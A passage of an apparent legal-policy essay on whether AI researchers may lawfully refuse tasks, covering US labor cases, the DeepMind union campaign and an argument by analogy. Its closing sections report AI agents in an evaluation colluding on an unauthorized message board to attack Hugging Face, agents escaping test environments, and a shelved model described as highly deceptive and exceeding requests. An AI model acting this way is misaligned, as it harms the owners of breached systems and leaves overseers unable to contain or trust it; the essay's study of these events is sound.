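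A claim of conscience is therefore strongest when few people share it. If one researcher will not release a model, a colleague can do it instead. But if thirty researchers object and nobody else knows how to do it, the company can show a substantial cost under *Groff*, and a German employer can more easily argue that it needs these particular employees for the work.

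## Refusing together: walkouts under US labor law

US labor law protects employees for acting together, whereas a claim of conscience gets weaker as more colleagues share it. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector employees, with or without a union, a right to "concerted activity", which means acting together, or for one another, over their working conditions. If an employer fires them for it, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the Act, can order the employer to take them back and pay their lost wages. It cannot award punitive damages, as Fortune (2019) noted.

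### The machinists who went home

The main case on walkouts without a union is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Labor Relations Board v. Washington Aluminum Co.* (1962). The company's machine shop in Baltimore had no insulation, and workers often had to open its outside doors. Several machinists had complained to the foreman about the cold, with little result. On January 5, 1959, the temperature outside fell to 11 degrees Fahrenheit, and the furnace that supplied most of the shop's heat had broken down overnight. The foreman saw the machinists huddled together and said that if they had any guts they would go home.

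One of them, a Mr. Caron, repeated this to the others and said he was leaving. After a short discussion, seven of the eight machinists on the shift walked out. One later testified that they thought leaving might get some heat into the plant. The company's president fired all seven that morning.

The Board ordered the company to reinstate them, but a federal appeals court refused to enforce the order because the men had left without giving the company a chance to meet a demand. The Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to none, holding that the men, who had no union to speak for them, did not have to make a specific demand first. The company also pointed out that it was already repairing the furnace. Justice Hugo Black replied that this might make the walkout "unnecessary and unwise", but that the reasonableness of a decision to act together does not affect whether a labor dispute exists.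 The company could not rely on its rule against leaving without the foreman's permission either, because such a rule would let it forbid any walkout.

Workers who refuse alone usually have to defend their judgement. Deemer and Cornwell, the maintenance workers at Whirlpool, needed a reasonable fear of death or serious injury. A Californian who refuses an illegal order has to be right about the law. The machinists only had to show that they were protesting together about their own working conditions. The Court added that leaving seemed "a perfectly natural and reasonable thing to do", so the case did not test how unwise a protected walkout can be. Still, under this rule AI researchers would not have to defend a forecast, which is where most of their other claims fail, provided that their dispute counts as one about working conditions.

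### Section 502 and the distrusted foremen

Employees with a union contract may have given up the right to walk out. Many contracts contain a promise not to strike, and courts normally infer one from an agreement to send disputes to a neutral arbitrator. Strikers who break the promise can lose their jobs. But under Section 502 of the Labor Management Relations Act, employees who stop work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions for work at the place of employment" are not legally on strike, so they have not broken the promise.

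In *Gateway Coal Co. v. Mine Workers* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court explained what evidence workers need when they walk out over a danger. In April 1971 a ventilation structure collapsed in a Pennsylvania coal mine, and the airflow in one section fell from its normal 28,000 cubic feet per minute to 11,000. That was still above the legal minimum, but weak airflow lets coal dust and flammable gas build up. Three foremen had recorded no reduction in airflow. The state prosecuted them for falsifying the records, and the miners refused to work until the company had suspended all three. When the company brought two of them back with the charges still pending, miners on every shift went on strike. The union refused the company's offer of arbitration, and the company went to court to end the strike.

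The appeals court thought an honest fear of danger was enough to invoke section 502. The Supreme Court disagreed by eight votes to one and required "ascertainable, objective evidence" of an abnormally dangerous condition. In its view, the miners had only a "generalized doubt" about their supervisors' competence and integrity. If that were enough, any employee who distrusted a colleague could demand the colleague's dismissal and walk off the job. The trial judge had also required the company to suspend the two foremen until the arbitrator ruled, which removed whatever danger they posed. The arbitrator later let them return.

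Justice Douglas, dissenting, objected that the suspicions were not vague. The foremen had not contested the charges, and the federal government classed the mine as especially hazardous. He had a point, since a false safety record is fairly objective evidence about the person who wrote it. But the majority wanted evidence of a present threat, and a past falsification shows only that such a threat might go unnoticed.

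AI researchers who distrust their company's safety evaluators would be in much the same position as the miners. Even proof that a colleague had falsified an earlier evaluation might not satisfy the majority's test. The researcher in California has better evidence, because the tests show that the model itself deceives its operators. But section 502, like OSHA's regulation, covers only danger at the workplace, so it would not cover the training run. A researcher without a union contract has made no promise not to strike and would rely on section 7 anyway.

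### One driver and a union contract

A worker who refuses alone can sometimes count as acting in concert. James Brown drove a garbage truck for City Disposal, which hauled Detroit's garbage. In May 1979, a truck with bad brakes nearly hit his. Two days later his own truck needed repairs, and a supervisor told him to drive the one with the bad brakes. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Labor Relations Board v. City Disposal Systems Inc.* (1984), Brown refused, and a second supervisor told him that half the trucks had problems. Brown asked if the supervisor was going to "put the garbage ahead of the safety of the men". The company fired Brown, and his union declined to pursue his grievance.

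The union's contract said that the company would not require employees to drive unsafe vehicles, and that they could refuse unless the refusal was "unjustified". Brown did not mention the contract, but the U.S. Supreme Court held, five to four, that the Board could treat his refusal as concerted. The Court reasoned that employees had won the clause by acting together, and that a driver who honestly and reasonably invokes it is continuing that collective action. The driver does not have to cite the contract, as long as the complaint is reasonably clear.

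The Court did not decide whether the law protected Brown's refusal. The company argued that the contract applied only if the truck really was unsafe, and the Court left that question to the lower court. A refusal based on a reasonable mistake can therefore be concerted, but a strict contract might still leave the worker unprotected.

A union contract could give AI staff a refusal right that no statute provides. If a union at the researcher's company negotiated a clause letting staff refuse to start a training run while the previous model's deceptions remain unexplained, one researcher could invoke it alone, as Brown did. The dispute would then be about the contract rather than the future of AI. Without a contract, a researcher who refuses only on their own behalf is probably not acting in concert, but one who speaks for colleagues or tries to get them to join has a better claim.

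### Who may walk out, and how

The Act excludes supervisors, whatever their job title. A supervisor is someone who uses independent judgement on the employer's behalf to exercise powers such as hiring, disciplining, assigning or directing other employees. The Supreme Court has also excluded managers who help make company policy. The Act covers professionals, so an engineer who writes training code has section 7 rights. A team leader who decides which engineers do what may not have them, in which case the company could fire that leader for joining the engineers' walkout. A walkout could therefore lose some of the people who best understand the model and whom others would follow.

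Employees who walk out usually have to stop work completely to be legally protected. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) and the courts protect full strikes but not partial or intermittent ones (Landry, 2016, *Fair Responses to Unfair Labor Practices*). In a partial strike, employees stay at work but refuse some of their duties. The usual objection is that they are being paid while choosing which duties to perform. The NLRB General Counsel (2016), the agency's chief prosecutor, proposed protecting some repeated strikes but still required "a complete cessation of work" each time. The Board did not loosen the rule, and in 2019 it held that employees who had struck several times had no protection (CalChamber, *Legality of Intermittent or Partial Strike*).

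Employees can protest at work without striking. CalChamber describes a case in which the Board ruled against the telephone company Ohio Bell for warning employees who came to work in street clothes to protest a shortage of uniforms.

The rule on partial strikes makes it hard to combine section 7 with the safety laws. Like OSHA, the Communications Workers of America union advises workers who refuse a dangerous task not to walk off the job, and it also tells them to offer to do other, safe work. That is good advice for a claim under safety law, but an employee who follows it while relying on section 7 may be carrying out a partial strike. To be protected by section 7, the researcher who would gladly keep studying the model's deceptions would have to stop that work too. A group would also lose protection if it walked out each time the company began a new training run, because the Board does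 not protect "a plan to strike, return to work, and strike again", according to the NLRB's *NLRA and the Right to Strike*.

Even protected strikers can be replaced. The NLRB calls people who strike for better pay or conditions economic strikers. Their employer may not fire them but may hire permanent replacements, and replaced strikers who want to return go on a preferential hiring list. Employees who strike against an unfair labor practice, such as the illegal dismissal of a colleague, have stronger protection. They get their jobs back even if the employer has to dismiss their replacements.

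### Protest over what a product does to others

The machinists walked out over cold that they felt themselves, whereas AI staff who object to a model mostly worry about other people. This difference may matter because the Act defines a labor dispute as a controversy over "terms, tenure or conditions of employment". A case against Google raised the question of whether an objection to the employer's product or customers can fit that definition, but it ended without an answer.

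In 2019 Paul Duke, Rebecca Rivers and Sophie Waldman organized Google colleagues against possible contracts with the US border agency. Google fired them that November, saying they had broken its data security rules. The NLRB's general counsel, a Trump appointee, accused Google of illegally firing two other activists, Laurence Berland and Kathryn Spiers, but dismissed the claims of Duke, Rivers and Waldman. His office thought their campaign fell outside the organizing that the Act protects. President Biden's acting general counsel, Peter Ohr, revived the claims in May 2021 and wrote that Google had "arguably violated" the law, according to Bloomberg News' *Biden Labor Board Counsel Revives Fired Googlers’ Claims* (2021). The campaign had some connection to working conditions, since the three said they were also acting for immigrant colleagues affected by Trump's border policies.

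At the trial, a lawyer for Google argued that its employees have no right to protest the company's clients. No judge ruled on the argument. Berland settled privately in July 2021 (Fortune, 2021), and the others settled in March 2022. VICE's *Google Settles With 4 Engineers Over Complaint It Fired Them for Organizing* reports that none of the four engineers in the later settlement got their jobs back.

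The settlements set no precedent, and two general counsels had read the same facts in opposite ways. The general counsel decides which charges the agency will prosecute. President Trump is in office again and appoints the general counsel, so employees who protest about a product could not count on Ohr's reading. By contrast, HR Dive reported that the Board's lawyers found the Act protected another Google engineer, whose posts were clearly about working conditions. The posts discussed workplace rules and the treatment of employees with unpopular views on diversity.

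Google's argument has some merit. Almost every business decision offends some employee, and Congress wrote the Act to deal with disputes about employment. But a company's choice of projects also determines what work its engineers do. Workers whom Google fired after a later protest over its contract with Israel made a similar argument to the Board. Data Center Knowledge's *Fired Google Workers Who Protested Israel Deal File Complaint With Labor Board* reports that they called their protest "directly and explicitly connected to their terms and conditions of work".

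That argument is stronger for engineers on the disputed project, who are objecting to their own duties, than for engineers on other teams, who are objecting to what the company does. The Supreme Court held in 1978 that employees may act together over matters beyond their own workplace, such as the minimum wage, but warned that the connection to their interests as employees can become too weak for the law to protect them. A group that refuses its own assignment solely to protect strangers would be close to that limit, and possibly beyond it.

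### Ten researchers and a training run

Suppose the researcher persuades nine colleagues to join in refusing to start the next training run. None of the ten is a supervisor, and all will carry on with their other work. They write to the manager that a model nobody understands could seriously harm the public.

The company could probably fire all ten. Their letter does not mention their own working conditions, and refusing one task while doing the rest looks like a partial strike, which federal labor law does not protect. Walking out entirely would avoid the partial-strike problem, but the letter would still not mention their working conditions. They could argue that having to build something dangerous is a condition of their employment, but they would first have to persuade the National Labor Relations Board's general counsel to prosecute the case.

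In another version of the case, the complaint is about hours and staffing. The company no longer trusts its automated monitoring, because the model has deceived it, so it orders the ten researchers to take turns watching the run through the night for six weeks. They ask for more staff, the manager refuses, and all ten stop work and go home. This is very close to *Washington Aluminum*. Hours and staffing are ordinary working conditions, and the researchers would not have to prove that the model is dangerous or even that the schedule is unreasonable. The company could not lawfully fire them for walking out, though it could look for permanent replacements. If it fired them anyway, they would have 180 days to file a charge with the NLRB.

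The weakness of this version is that the company can end the dispute by hiring a night shift. The training run would then go ahead, and researchers who had really walked out over the public danger would have to come back or find another complaint. The company might also argue that the complaint about night shifts was a pretext. The ten's best answer would be that they had complained about their hours before, as the machinists had about the cold.

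The safety report falls somewhere in between. Researchers made to sign conclusions they reject may fear for their professional reputations or worry about being blamed after an accident. Those burdens fall on the researchers themselves, so if ten of them walked out to demand that nobody have to sign a judgement they disagree with, they would have a decent argument that they were protesting a working condition. The company could meet their demand and still release the model, with a report signed by somebody else.

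### Andrias on the power of AI workers

Kate Andrias, who teaches labor law at Columbia, argues in *The Tech Workers Building A.I. Are Scared of It, Too* (May 2026) that AI workers have more power than they may realize. Engineers who build generative AI are expensive to hire and train and hard to replace. She says they also understand their systems better than executives or regulators do, and can see risks earlier. By acting together, she argues, they could protect the public as well as themselves. Her example is the Hollywood writers and actors who won limits on studios' use of AI through strikes and bargaining, without waiting for Congress.

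Andrias acknowledges that employers can delay recognizing a union for months or years with legal challenges, and that the penalties for illegally firing organizers "are nearly nonexistent". Employers also have to bargain only with their own employees, while building AI involves contractors, data annotators and cloud workers at many other firms. Only 1.3 percent of workers in US professional and technical services belong to a union, compared with 6 percent in the private sector as a whole. Many tech workers are well paid and identify with management, though she thinks their belief that technology should benefit society can push them to organize when an employer betrays it.

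The Hollywood example supports Andrias's argument better on jobs than on safety. Writers and actors were bargaining over their own scripts, voices and likenesses, which are much closer to ordinary working conditions than a model's danger to the public. Her point about replacement is more useful to the ten researchers. The law lets the company replace them if they strike, but that right is of little use if the run has to start this week and the company cannot find ten other people who know how to do it. If the company has a hundred people who can, the ten have much less power. The engineers' advantage may not last, since Andrias reports that some fear AI will take their own jobs.

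## Google and DeepMind staff who asked for a right to refuse

Andrias's claim that AI engineers have power over their employers has been partly tested at Google, where staff have protested against military work since 2018. In 2026, employees at Google DeepMind's London office asked for a right to decline projects on moral grounds. They want this right included in a union agreement with the company, but at the start of December they had not yet voted on union representation.

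### Project Maven and the engineers who declined a task

Project Maven was a Pentagon program to bring AI into drone operations. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the company's part in it, and several resigned, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026). Google gave up the contract and published a commitment not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

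Bloomberg reported in June 2018 that a small group of engineers in Google's cloud division had declined to build an "air gap", a security feature that physically separates a customer's computers from other networks. Their refusal was closer to what the researcher in the running example has in mind. Google wanted the feature so it could compete for sensitive military contracts. Colleagues called the engineers the Group of Nine, and Google reportedly postponed the feature.

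Probably no law would have stopped Google from firing all nine. Building an air gap is legal and endangers nobody in the office, and US labor law does not protect partial strikes. But Bloomberg described them as influential, and firing them during the Maven dispute would have hurt the company.

Neither success had much effect outside Google. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* notes that Maven continued without Google and has reportedly helped select targets in the Iran war. In February 2025, Google quietly removed the commitment on weapons and surveillance from its website.

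### The Nimbus dismissals

Project Nimbus is a contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI tools to Israel. In April 2024, employees who opposed it held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. Google fired 28 people within days, and more soon afterwards. It said they had occupied offices and kept colleagues from working, while the organizers said some of those fired had not taken part. The fired workers told the National Labor Relations Board that their protest concerned their own working conditions.

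A right to refuse would protect an engineer who declines to write code for Nimbus, but not one who joins an office sit-in to stop other people writing it. The Group of Nine had only withheld their own work, which may partly explain why they fared better, but Google had also become less tolerant of protest by 2024.

That year about 200 of DeepMind's staff, or 5 percent, also objected, signing a letter that urged the company to drop its military contracts, according to Nover's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*.

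### The 2026 campaign in London

In late April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". More than 600 Google employees had signed a letter against the deal.

About a week later, DeepMind employees in the Communication Workers Union (CWU) asked Google to recognize the CWU and another union, Unite, as the representatives of about 1,000 staff in London. Recognition means that an employer agrees to bargain with a union. The CWU said that 98 percent of its members at DeepMind had backed the request, but a DeepMind spokesperson pointed out to Nolan that the other staff had not voted.

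The employees wanted Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI, restore the commitment it had dropped, and create an independent ethics body. They also asked for an individual right to refuse, which The Verge Today reported as a right to abstain from projects that violate an employee's "personal moral or ethical standards". Under that wording, an employee would not have to show that a project was dangerous or illegal, or that the objection resembled a religious belief.

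DeepMind staff around the world were also considering "research strikes", in which they would avoid work likely to significantly improve core products such as Gemini. Such a strike would take effect slowly, since users would not notice for some time that Gemini had stopped improving. Managers might also have trouble detecting it, because much research fails to improve anything.

On May 19, Google declined to recognize the unions voluntarily but offered talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. According to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026), this opened a 20-working-day window, which the two sides could extend. If the talks failed, the unions could apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent body that can force an employer to recognize a union. In its statement, Google described the declined request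 as one "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday" and did not mention military work or moral refusal. CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) repeated the demand for a "right of moral refusal" and predicted a formal ballot within months.

*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that by December 1 the ballot was approaching and the group it covered had grown to about 1,200 people. The organizers still wanted any agreement to include a right to refuse, especially for work that would help governments kill civilians indiscriminately or automate killing without limits. Management replied that staff could negotiate only over holiday pay and hours. Steinhorn's account relies largely on people who support the union, including two anonymous employees, but the reply it describes is consistent with Google's statement in May.

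Meanwhile, Sofia Liguori, a research engineer and member of the campaign, had resigned over DeepMind's military contracts, as Biddle (2026) reported in October in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. She objected that the contracts did not require enough human oversight of automated decisions to kill. She told Steinhorn that she had become so ashamed of working for Google that she could not find any motivation, so permission to avoid military projects might not have persuaded her to stay.

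*Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reported in November that Google would let Prospect, a rival union, recruit in its British offices under a new law on workplace access. This access does not give Prospect the right to bargain for staff.

### What recognition would oblige Google to discuss

Since April 6, 2026, a union has needed only a majority of the votes cast to win a recognition ballot, according to the government notice *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025*. Previously, the votes in favor also had to equal at least 40 percent of the group the union wants to represent, which at DeepMind would have meant 480 of 1,200 people. If only 500 people vote now, 251 votes are enough. The law firm Osborne Clarke says the Central Arbitration Committee will accept an application only if at least 10 percent of the group belongs to the union.

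But winning the ballot would not oblige the employer to negotiate over the refusal clause. When the committee imposes recognition, the *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992* defines collective bargaining as negotiations "relating to pay, hours and holidays", unless the two sides agree to cover more. A broader definition elsewhere in the Act includes the allocation of work and duties between workers, which would fit a refusal clause well, but Parliament expressly excluded that definition from compulsory recognition.

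The leading case on the shorter definition is the Court of Appeal's *British Airline Pilots Association v Jet2.Com Ltd* (2017). The pilots' union had won compulsory recognition at Jet2, a budget airline, and proposed detailed rules for drawing up rosters. Jet2 refused to discuss most of them, arguing that it only had to negotiate core terms that would become rights in a pilot's contract, and that it needed to stay flexible.

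The court sided with the union on most of the proposals. Jet2 had to negotiate over any proposal that related to pay, hours or holidays in the ordinary sense of those words, even if it would give no pilot an enforceable right. That included how early Jet2 published rosters and how pilots could swap duties, but not a lounge for pilots on standby or temporary postings to other bases. One disputed proposal would have given matching rosters to couples who both flew for Jet2. Jet2 called this a matter of allocating duties, but Lord Justice Underhill replied that it was "not aimed at the content of duties but at the time" when pilots performed them.

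DeepMind's management is probably right that it would not have to discuss a right to refuse military projects, because such a right concerns the content of duties. The union might achieve part of its aim by bargaining over the pay of people who refuse. For example, it could propose that an engineer who leaves a project on moral grounds keeps the same salary and bonus. That proposal relates to pay, but Google could answer that there is nothing to discuss until it allows such refusals. Underhill accepted that the connection to pay, hours or holidays can be too remote.

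Even on subjects the law does cover, an employer has to negotiate but does not have to agree. Underhill made this point in answer to Jet2's worry about flexibility, since the airline could reject any rule it thought would harm the business. Google would therefore have to agree first to discuss a refusal clause and then to accept it.

Google might give that consent in return for something else. The minister who introduced the short list in 1999 called it "minimalist" and expected both sides to find it restrictive, which would encourage them to agree on a wider one. He gave the example of an employer that agrees to bargain about pensions if the union accepts the employer's terms on time off for union duties. DeepMind's staff could offer to drop their demand for an ethics body in exchange for talks about individual refusals.

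The union could also call industrial action without being recognised. British law protects industrial action only after a ballot of the members concerned, and only if the dispute is mainly about employment matters such as terms and duties. A demand for a refusal clause meets that condition much more easily than a demand that Israel stop using Google's AI. After a proper ballot, a union can ask members to refuse some duties and continue with others, so a research strike could be lawful in London. The employer may respond by refusing to pay people who do only part of their job. DeepMind staff in California who joined the same research strike would probably have no protection, because American law treats it as a partial strike.

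### From a union agreement to an employee's contract

Even if Google agreed to a clause, the union could not normally sue the company for breaking it. Section 179 of the 1992 Act presumes that an agreement between a union and an employer is not an enforceable contract unless it is in writing and states that the parties intend it to be one.

An employee could enforce the clause if it became part of their own contract, which lawyers call incorporation. *Rectification, Employment Contracts, and Collective Agreements* (2025), in the Industrial Law Journal, stresses that no rule makes incorporation automatic. The usual method is a sentence in each contract that adopts the terms the union negotiates.

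Even then, a court may decide that the two sides never meant individual workers to be able to enforce a particular term. British Airways had agreed with its unions on minimum numbers of cabin crew. Crew members tried to enforce those numbers in *Malone v British Airways* (2010) and lost. The Court of Appeal discussed that decision in the Jet2 case. In *Malone*, Lady Justice Smith thought it "unthinkable" that the parties had meant to let one or a few crew members halt a flight by refusing to work short-handed. The numbers protected the crew as a group and were binding only in honor.

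Google's lawyers would cite *Malone* if three researchers used the clause to hold up the release of Gemini. The researchers would have a good answer, because a right to decline work on moral grounds makes little sense unless the individual employee can use it. Underhill made a similar distinction in the Jet2 case between crew numbers and a pilot's minimum days off. But a union would be wiser to settle the question in the drafting than to rely on that argument. The clause could state that it forms part of every employee's contract and that Google may give the refused work to someone else. Allowing Google to reassign the work would remove most of the danger that worried the court in *Malone*.

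If the contract included the clause, Google would breach it by disciplining an employee for a refusal the clause allowed. A dismissed employee could sue, but damages for breach of contract in Britain usually cover little more than pay for the notice period. The employee could also claim unfair dismissal, and would have a strong case because the contract permitted the refusal. A tribunal can order the employer to take the employee back, but the employer can usually avoid this by paying extra compensation, so the clause would make dismissal more expensive but would not prevent it.

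### Company policies on declining projects

A company can also let staff avoid projects without involving a union. In October 2018, after some Microsoft employees objected to its work for the US military, the company's president, Brad Smith, wrote that it supported "talent mobility" for employees who wanted to work on a different project or team, for whatever reason.

Microsoft's offer was generous in that an employee didn't have to prove a belief or a danger. But the company offered only to help the employee find another job internally. It didn't guarantee that one would exist or that the employee could stop the disputed work in the meantime. An engineer with rare skills might find that every suitable team was working on the same model.

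An employer can usually withdraw a policy on its own, as Google did when it deleted its commitment on weapons seven years after making it. Changing a term of an employment contract normally requires the employee's agreement, so DeepMind's staff have good reason to ask for a contractual right, even if their managers already let people change teams informally.

### Collective pressure, scarce skills and legal rights

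Collective pressure has produced the clearest success, Google's departure from Maven after the 2018 petition. It failed in 2026, when Google made the classified deal despite more than 600 signatures. Former and current employees told Nolan that layoffs, cost-cutting and spending on AI had since weakened their bargaining power. Google also had more to lose by giving in. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and others had signed similar contracts with the Pentagon. After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products.

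One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff had never had very direct leverage and had succeeded by making controversial projects more trouble than they were worth. On that view, the Maven petition worked because Google valued its staff more than the contract, and by 2026 the company may have decided that such contracts mattered more.

Scarce skills probably explain why Google did not replace the Group of Nine, and may also explain why DeepMind's managers have been "timid" in opposing the union, as Steinhorn puts it. She reports that DeepMind worries about losing researchers and has had no layoffs for years. Liguori argues that systems like Gemini need people to maintain them continuously, so their makers are vulnerable to strikes. But scarcity protects the researchers a company most wants to keep, and protects a junior engineer with the same objection much less. Some employees also want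 to organize now, before companies can say that automation has made researchers replaceable.

Publicity has been more effective against limits on staff speech than against military contracts. When Liguori resigned, she published DeepMind's employment agreement, which barred researchers for life from criticizing the company. According to Steinhorn, the company is now looking to amend those clauses in existing contracts as well. Google gives up little by letting former staff criticize it, but it would lose a customer by ending the Pentagon deal.

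Legal rights have played the smallest part in this history. The Group of Nine apparently won a postponement without one, and the workers fired over Nimbus had to argue about whether the law covered their protest. This may be because suitable rights were lacking, not because such rights have little value. Nobody at Google has yet had a contractual right to refuse, which would matter most to an employee with neither many supporters nor a rare skill.

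### A DeepMind clause and the three tasks

If Google accepted a right to abstain from projects that violate an employee's "personal moral or ethical standards", a DeepMind researcher in London could decline to train a model whose deceptions nobody can explain. The researcher would not have to forecast what the model will do, only sincerely believe that training such a model is wrong. British law on protected belief might also protect the refusal, but only after a dispute about whether the objection was a belief or an opinion.

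The word "projects" could be hard to apply to a general-purpose model. It suits a separate contract such as Maven, which an engineer can leave, but a general-purpose model is a single project with many uses. An engineer who improves Gemini's reasoning improves it for both schoolchildren and the Pentagon. Most of the laboratory could invoke a right that covers any work on a model an army uses, while a right limited to work done specially for the army would protect few people at DeepMind.

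If the whole model counts as the project, Google could respond to the researcher's refusal by moving them to another team, away from the deceptions they want to study. A right to decline particular tasks would suit the researcher better. They could then refuse to start the run, sign the report or release the model, and keep studying why the model deceives people.

Google would reasonably want conditions in return for a right to refuse, such as early notice, a proper handover, and an exception for emergencies. Notice would be easy to give for a training run that the company had planned for months. A handover would be harder for a safety report, because the company would need another evaluator who had seen the same results and was willing to sign.

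## Whether the precedents extend to AI work

DeepMind's staff want their employer to give them a right to refuse work because no law clearly does. A legislature could create such a right for AI staff generally, modeled on the existing laws. This table compares those laws on the points that matter most to an AI employee.

| Precedent | Whose danger counts | How soon it must come | What belief suffices | Must the task be illegal? | Who decides | What the refuser keeps |
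|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US workplace safety rule (*Whirlpool*) | The worker's own | Before OSHA could act | Reasonable fear of death or serious injury | No | OSHA, then a federal court if the government sues | Job and back pay, but perhaps not pay for the refused hours |
| US trucking and seamen's laws | The worker's or the public's | No set time | Reasonable fear of serious injury | No | Labor Department, then the courts | Job and back pay |
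| US railroad sign-off rule | Not specified, presumably anyone's | Imminently | Reasonable belief in a danger of death or serious injury | No | Labor Department, or a jury if it takes over 210 days | Job, seniority, back pay and damages |
| Britain's section 100(1)(e) | Anyone's | Imminently | Reasonable belief in a serious danger | No | Employment tribunal | Usually compensation, sometimes the job |
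| Ontario's section 43 | Any worker's | No set time | Reasonable grounds | No | Government inspector, during the refusal | Job, and pay for at least part of the dispute |
| California's section 1102.5(c) | No danger needed | Not relevant | The worker must be right about the law | Yes | Judge on the law, jury on the rest | Damages, possibly the job |
| New Jersey's Conscientious Employee Protection Act | The public's, if a clear public policy covers it | No set time | Reasonable belief | No, but a law or public policy must apply | Judge on the policy, jury on the rest | Damages, possibly the job |
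| Title VII | No danger needed | Not relevant | Sincere religious belief, or an equally strong moral one | No | Employer, then the courts | Job with changed duties, unless the change costs too much |
| German law on conscience | No danger needed | Not relevant | Serious moral conviction | No | Employer, then the labor courts | Job, if the employer has other suitable work |
| Section 7 of US labor law | No danger needed | Not relevant | A shared complaint about working conditions | No | National Labor Relations Board | Job, unless the employer hires a permanent replacement |

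Seamen already have most of the legal protections the researcher in California would need, according to OSHA's summary of the law that covers them. A right for AI staff to refuse dangerous work would therefore not require a new legal idea, but its supporters would have to show that AI work is similar enough to work on a ship.

### The argument from analogy

Supporters could argue as follows:

1. Employees should not lose their jobs for declining a task that they reasonably believe puts somebody in serious danger.
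2. This applies to danger to the public as well as danger to the employee.
3. Some tasks in AI development can put the public in serious danger, and the people who do them can sometimes tell.
4. AI work does not differ from the jobs that already have this protection in any way that justifies leaving it out.
5. AI employees should therefore have the protection too.

US law lets workers refuse work to protect their own lives, but only in the narrow form the Supreme Court upheld in *Whirlpool*. Congress has extended the right to cover the public's safety one industry at a time. A critic could infer that Congress does not want a general right, but it may only have been responding to industries that asked or had accidents. Britain has had a general right since 1996, and the disputes over it have involved ordinary things such as chicken and loose wires.

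Most of the disagreement will likely be over whether AI work is different. Critics can point out that the harm falls on strangers, that it may come months after the task, that experts disagree about it, and that another employee can do the refused work.

### Harm to strangers

Workers who refuse to risk their own lives are making a decision that is plainly theirs, but nobody appointed the AI researcher to protect the public. Government agencies have that job, and an elected legislature can decide how much risk to accept from AI, as it does with cars and medicines. The company might add that many members of the public want its model.

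The best reply is that strangers may need the protection of a refusal more than workers do. Unlike a machinist who fears a press, the people a model might injure may not know it exists, are not paid for the risk, and cannot escape it by quitting. US regulators also don't have to review the model first, whereas the FDA had to review the drug in *Pierce*.

The possible size of the harm could also make the right too broad. Suppose an employee thinks a training run has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people on earth. That averages out to 8,000 deaths, far more than a truck with bad brakes could cause. By the same arithmetic, the employee could justify refusing nearly every task at the company. Transport law avoids this by requiring a "real danger", which depends on how likely an injury is as well as how bad it would be. A law for AI staff would need a similar limit, even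 though some people reasonably think that a tiny chance of extinction matters more than a large chance of a crash.

### Harm that comes months later

Safety laws often require an imminent danger because workers with more time can use other remedies, and because predictions of more distant harm are less reliable. The first reason applies only weakly to AI, since OSHA has no power over training runs. The second applies more strongly, because between a training run and an injury, the company might add safeguards, find out why the model deceives people, or decide not to release it.

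But AI systems can also do harm before release. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, a test meant to find dangers before they reach the public. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the main attack began on July 8 and peaked within five days. An unreleased research prototype led it, and the models had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products.

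OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that they worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days and identified about 1,200 agents that had communicated on an unauthorized message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. One of the investigators, giving a personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published by Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and possibly the last.

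The agents in the incident broke into computers and took data, but no one has reported any injuries, so the incident does not show that such tests endanger lives. Most of the refusal laws would therefore not have protected an employee who predicted exactly what happened. Such an employee would have needed a reason to fear something worse, such as a break-in at a hospital. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. That makes the fear more reasonable, but the lack of a guarantee does not show that such harm is imminent.

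The incident also shows a weakness of any imminence test, because employees can refuse in time only if they can see the danger coming. OpenAI did not learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until about a week after the attack peaked. It acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A truck driver can feel that the brakes are soft, but an employee at an AI company that monitors its models poorly may have no evidence of danger until after the harm has occurred.

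OpenAI's response suggests that the training run deserves more concern than it might seem to. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. The paused work was reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks, is rewarded for success, and may run code and use other tools. OpenAI said it considered such runs and internal use of its newest models its riskiest work, partly because the models may have access to sensitive systems and networks. A researcher who had refused to start the largest run would have been asking for the hold that OpenAI itself then chose.

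OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was highly deceptive and willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The researcher's model has a similar problem, so the researcher could cite OpenAI's decision as evidence that a reasonable person might refuse to release such a model. But because OpenAI didn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody knows whether it would have hurt anyone. A company could also argue that the decision shows developers can catch these problems without giving researchers a right to refuse.

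Of the researcher's three tasks, releasing the model still comes closest to harming the public, though how close depends on who will use it and for what.

The training run could do harm sooner than the release if the model can run code and reach the internet while it trains. Signing the report is furthest from harm because the tests, which were the dangerous part in July, are over.

### Experts who disagree

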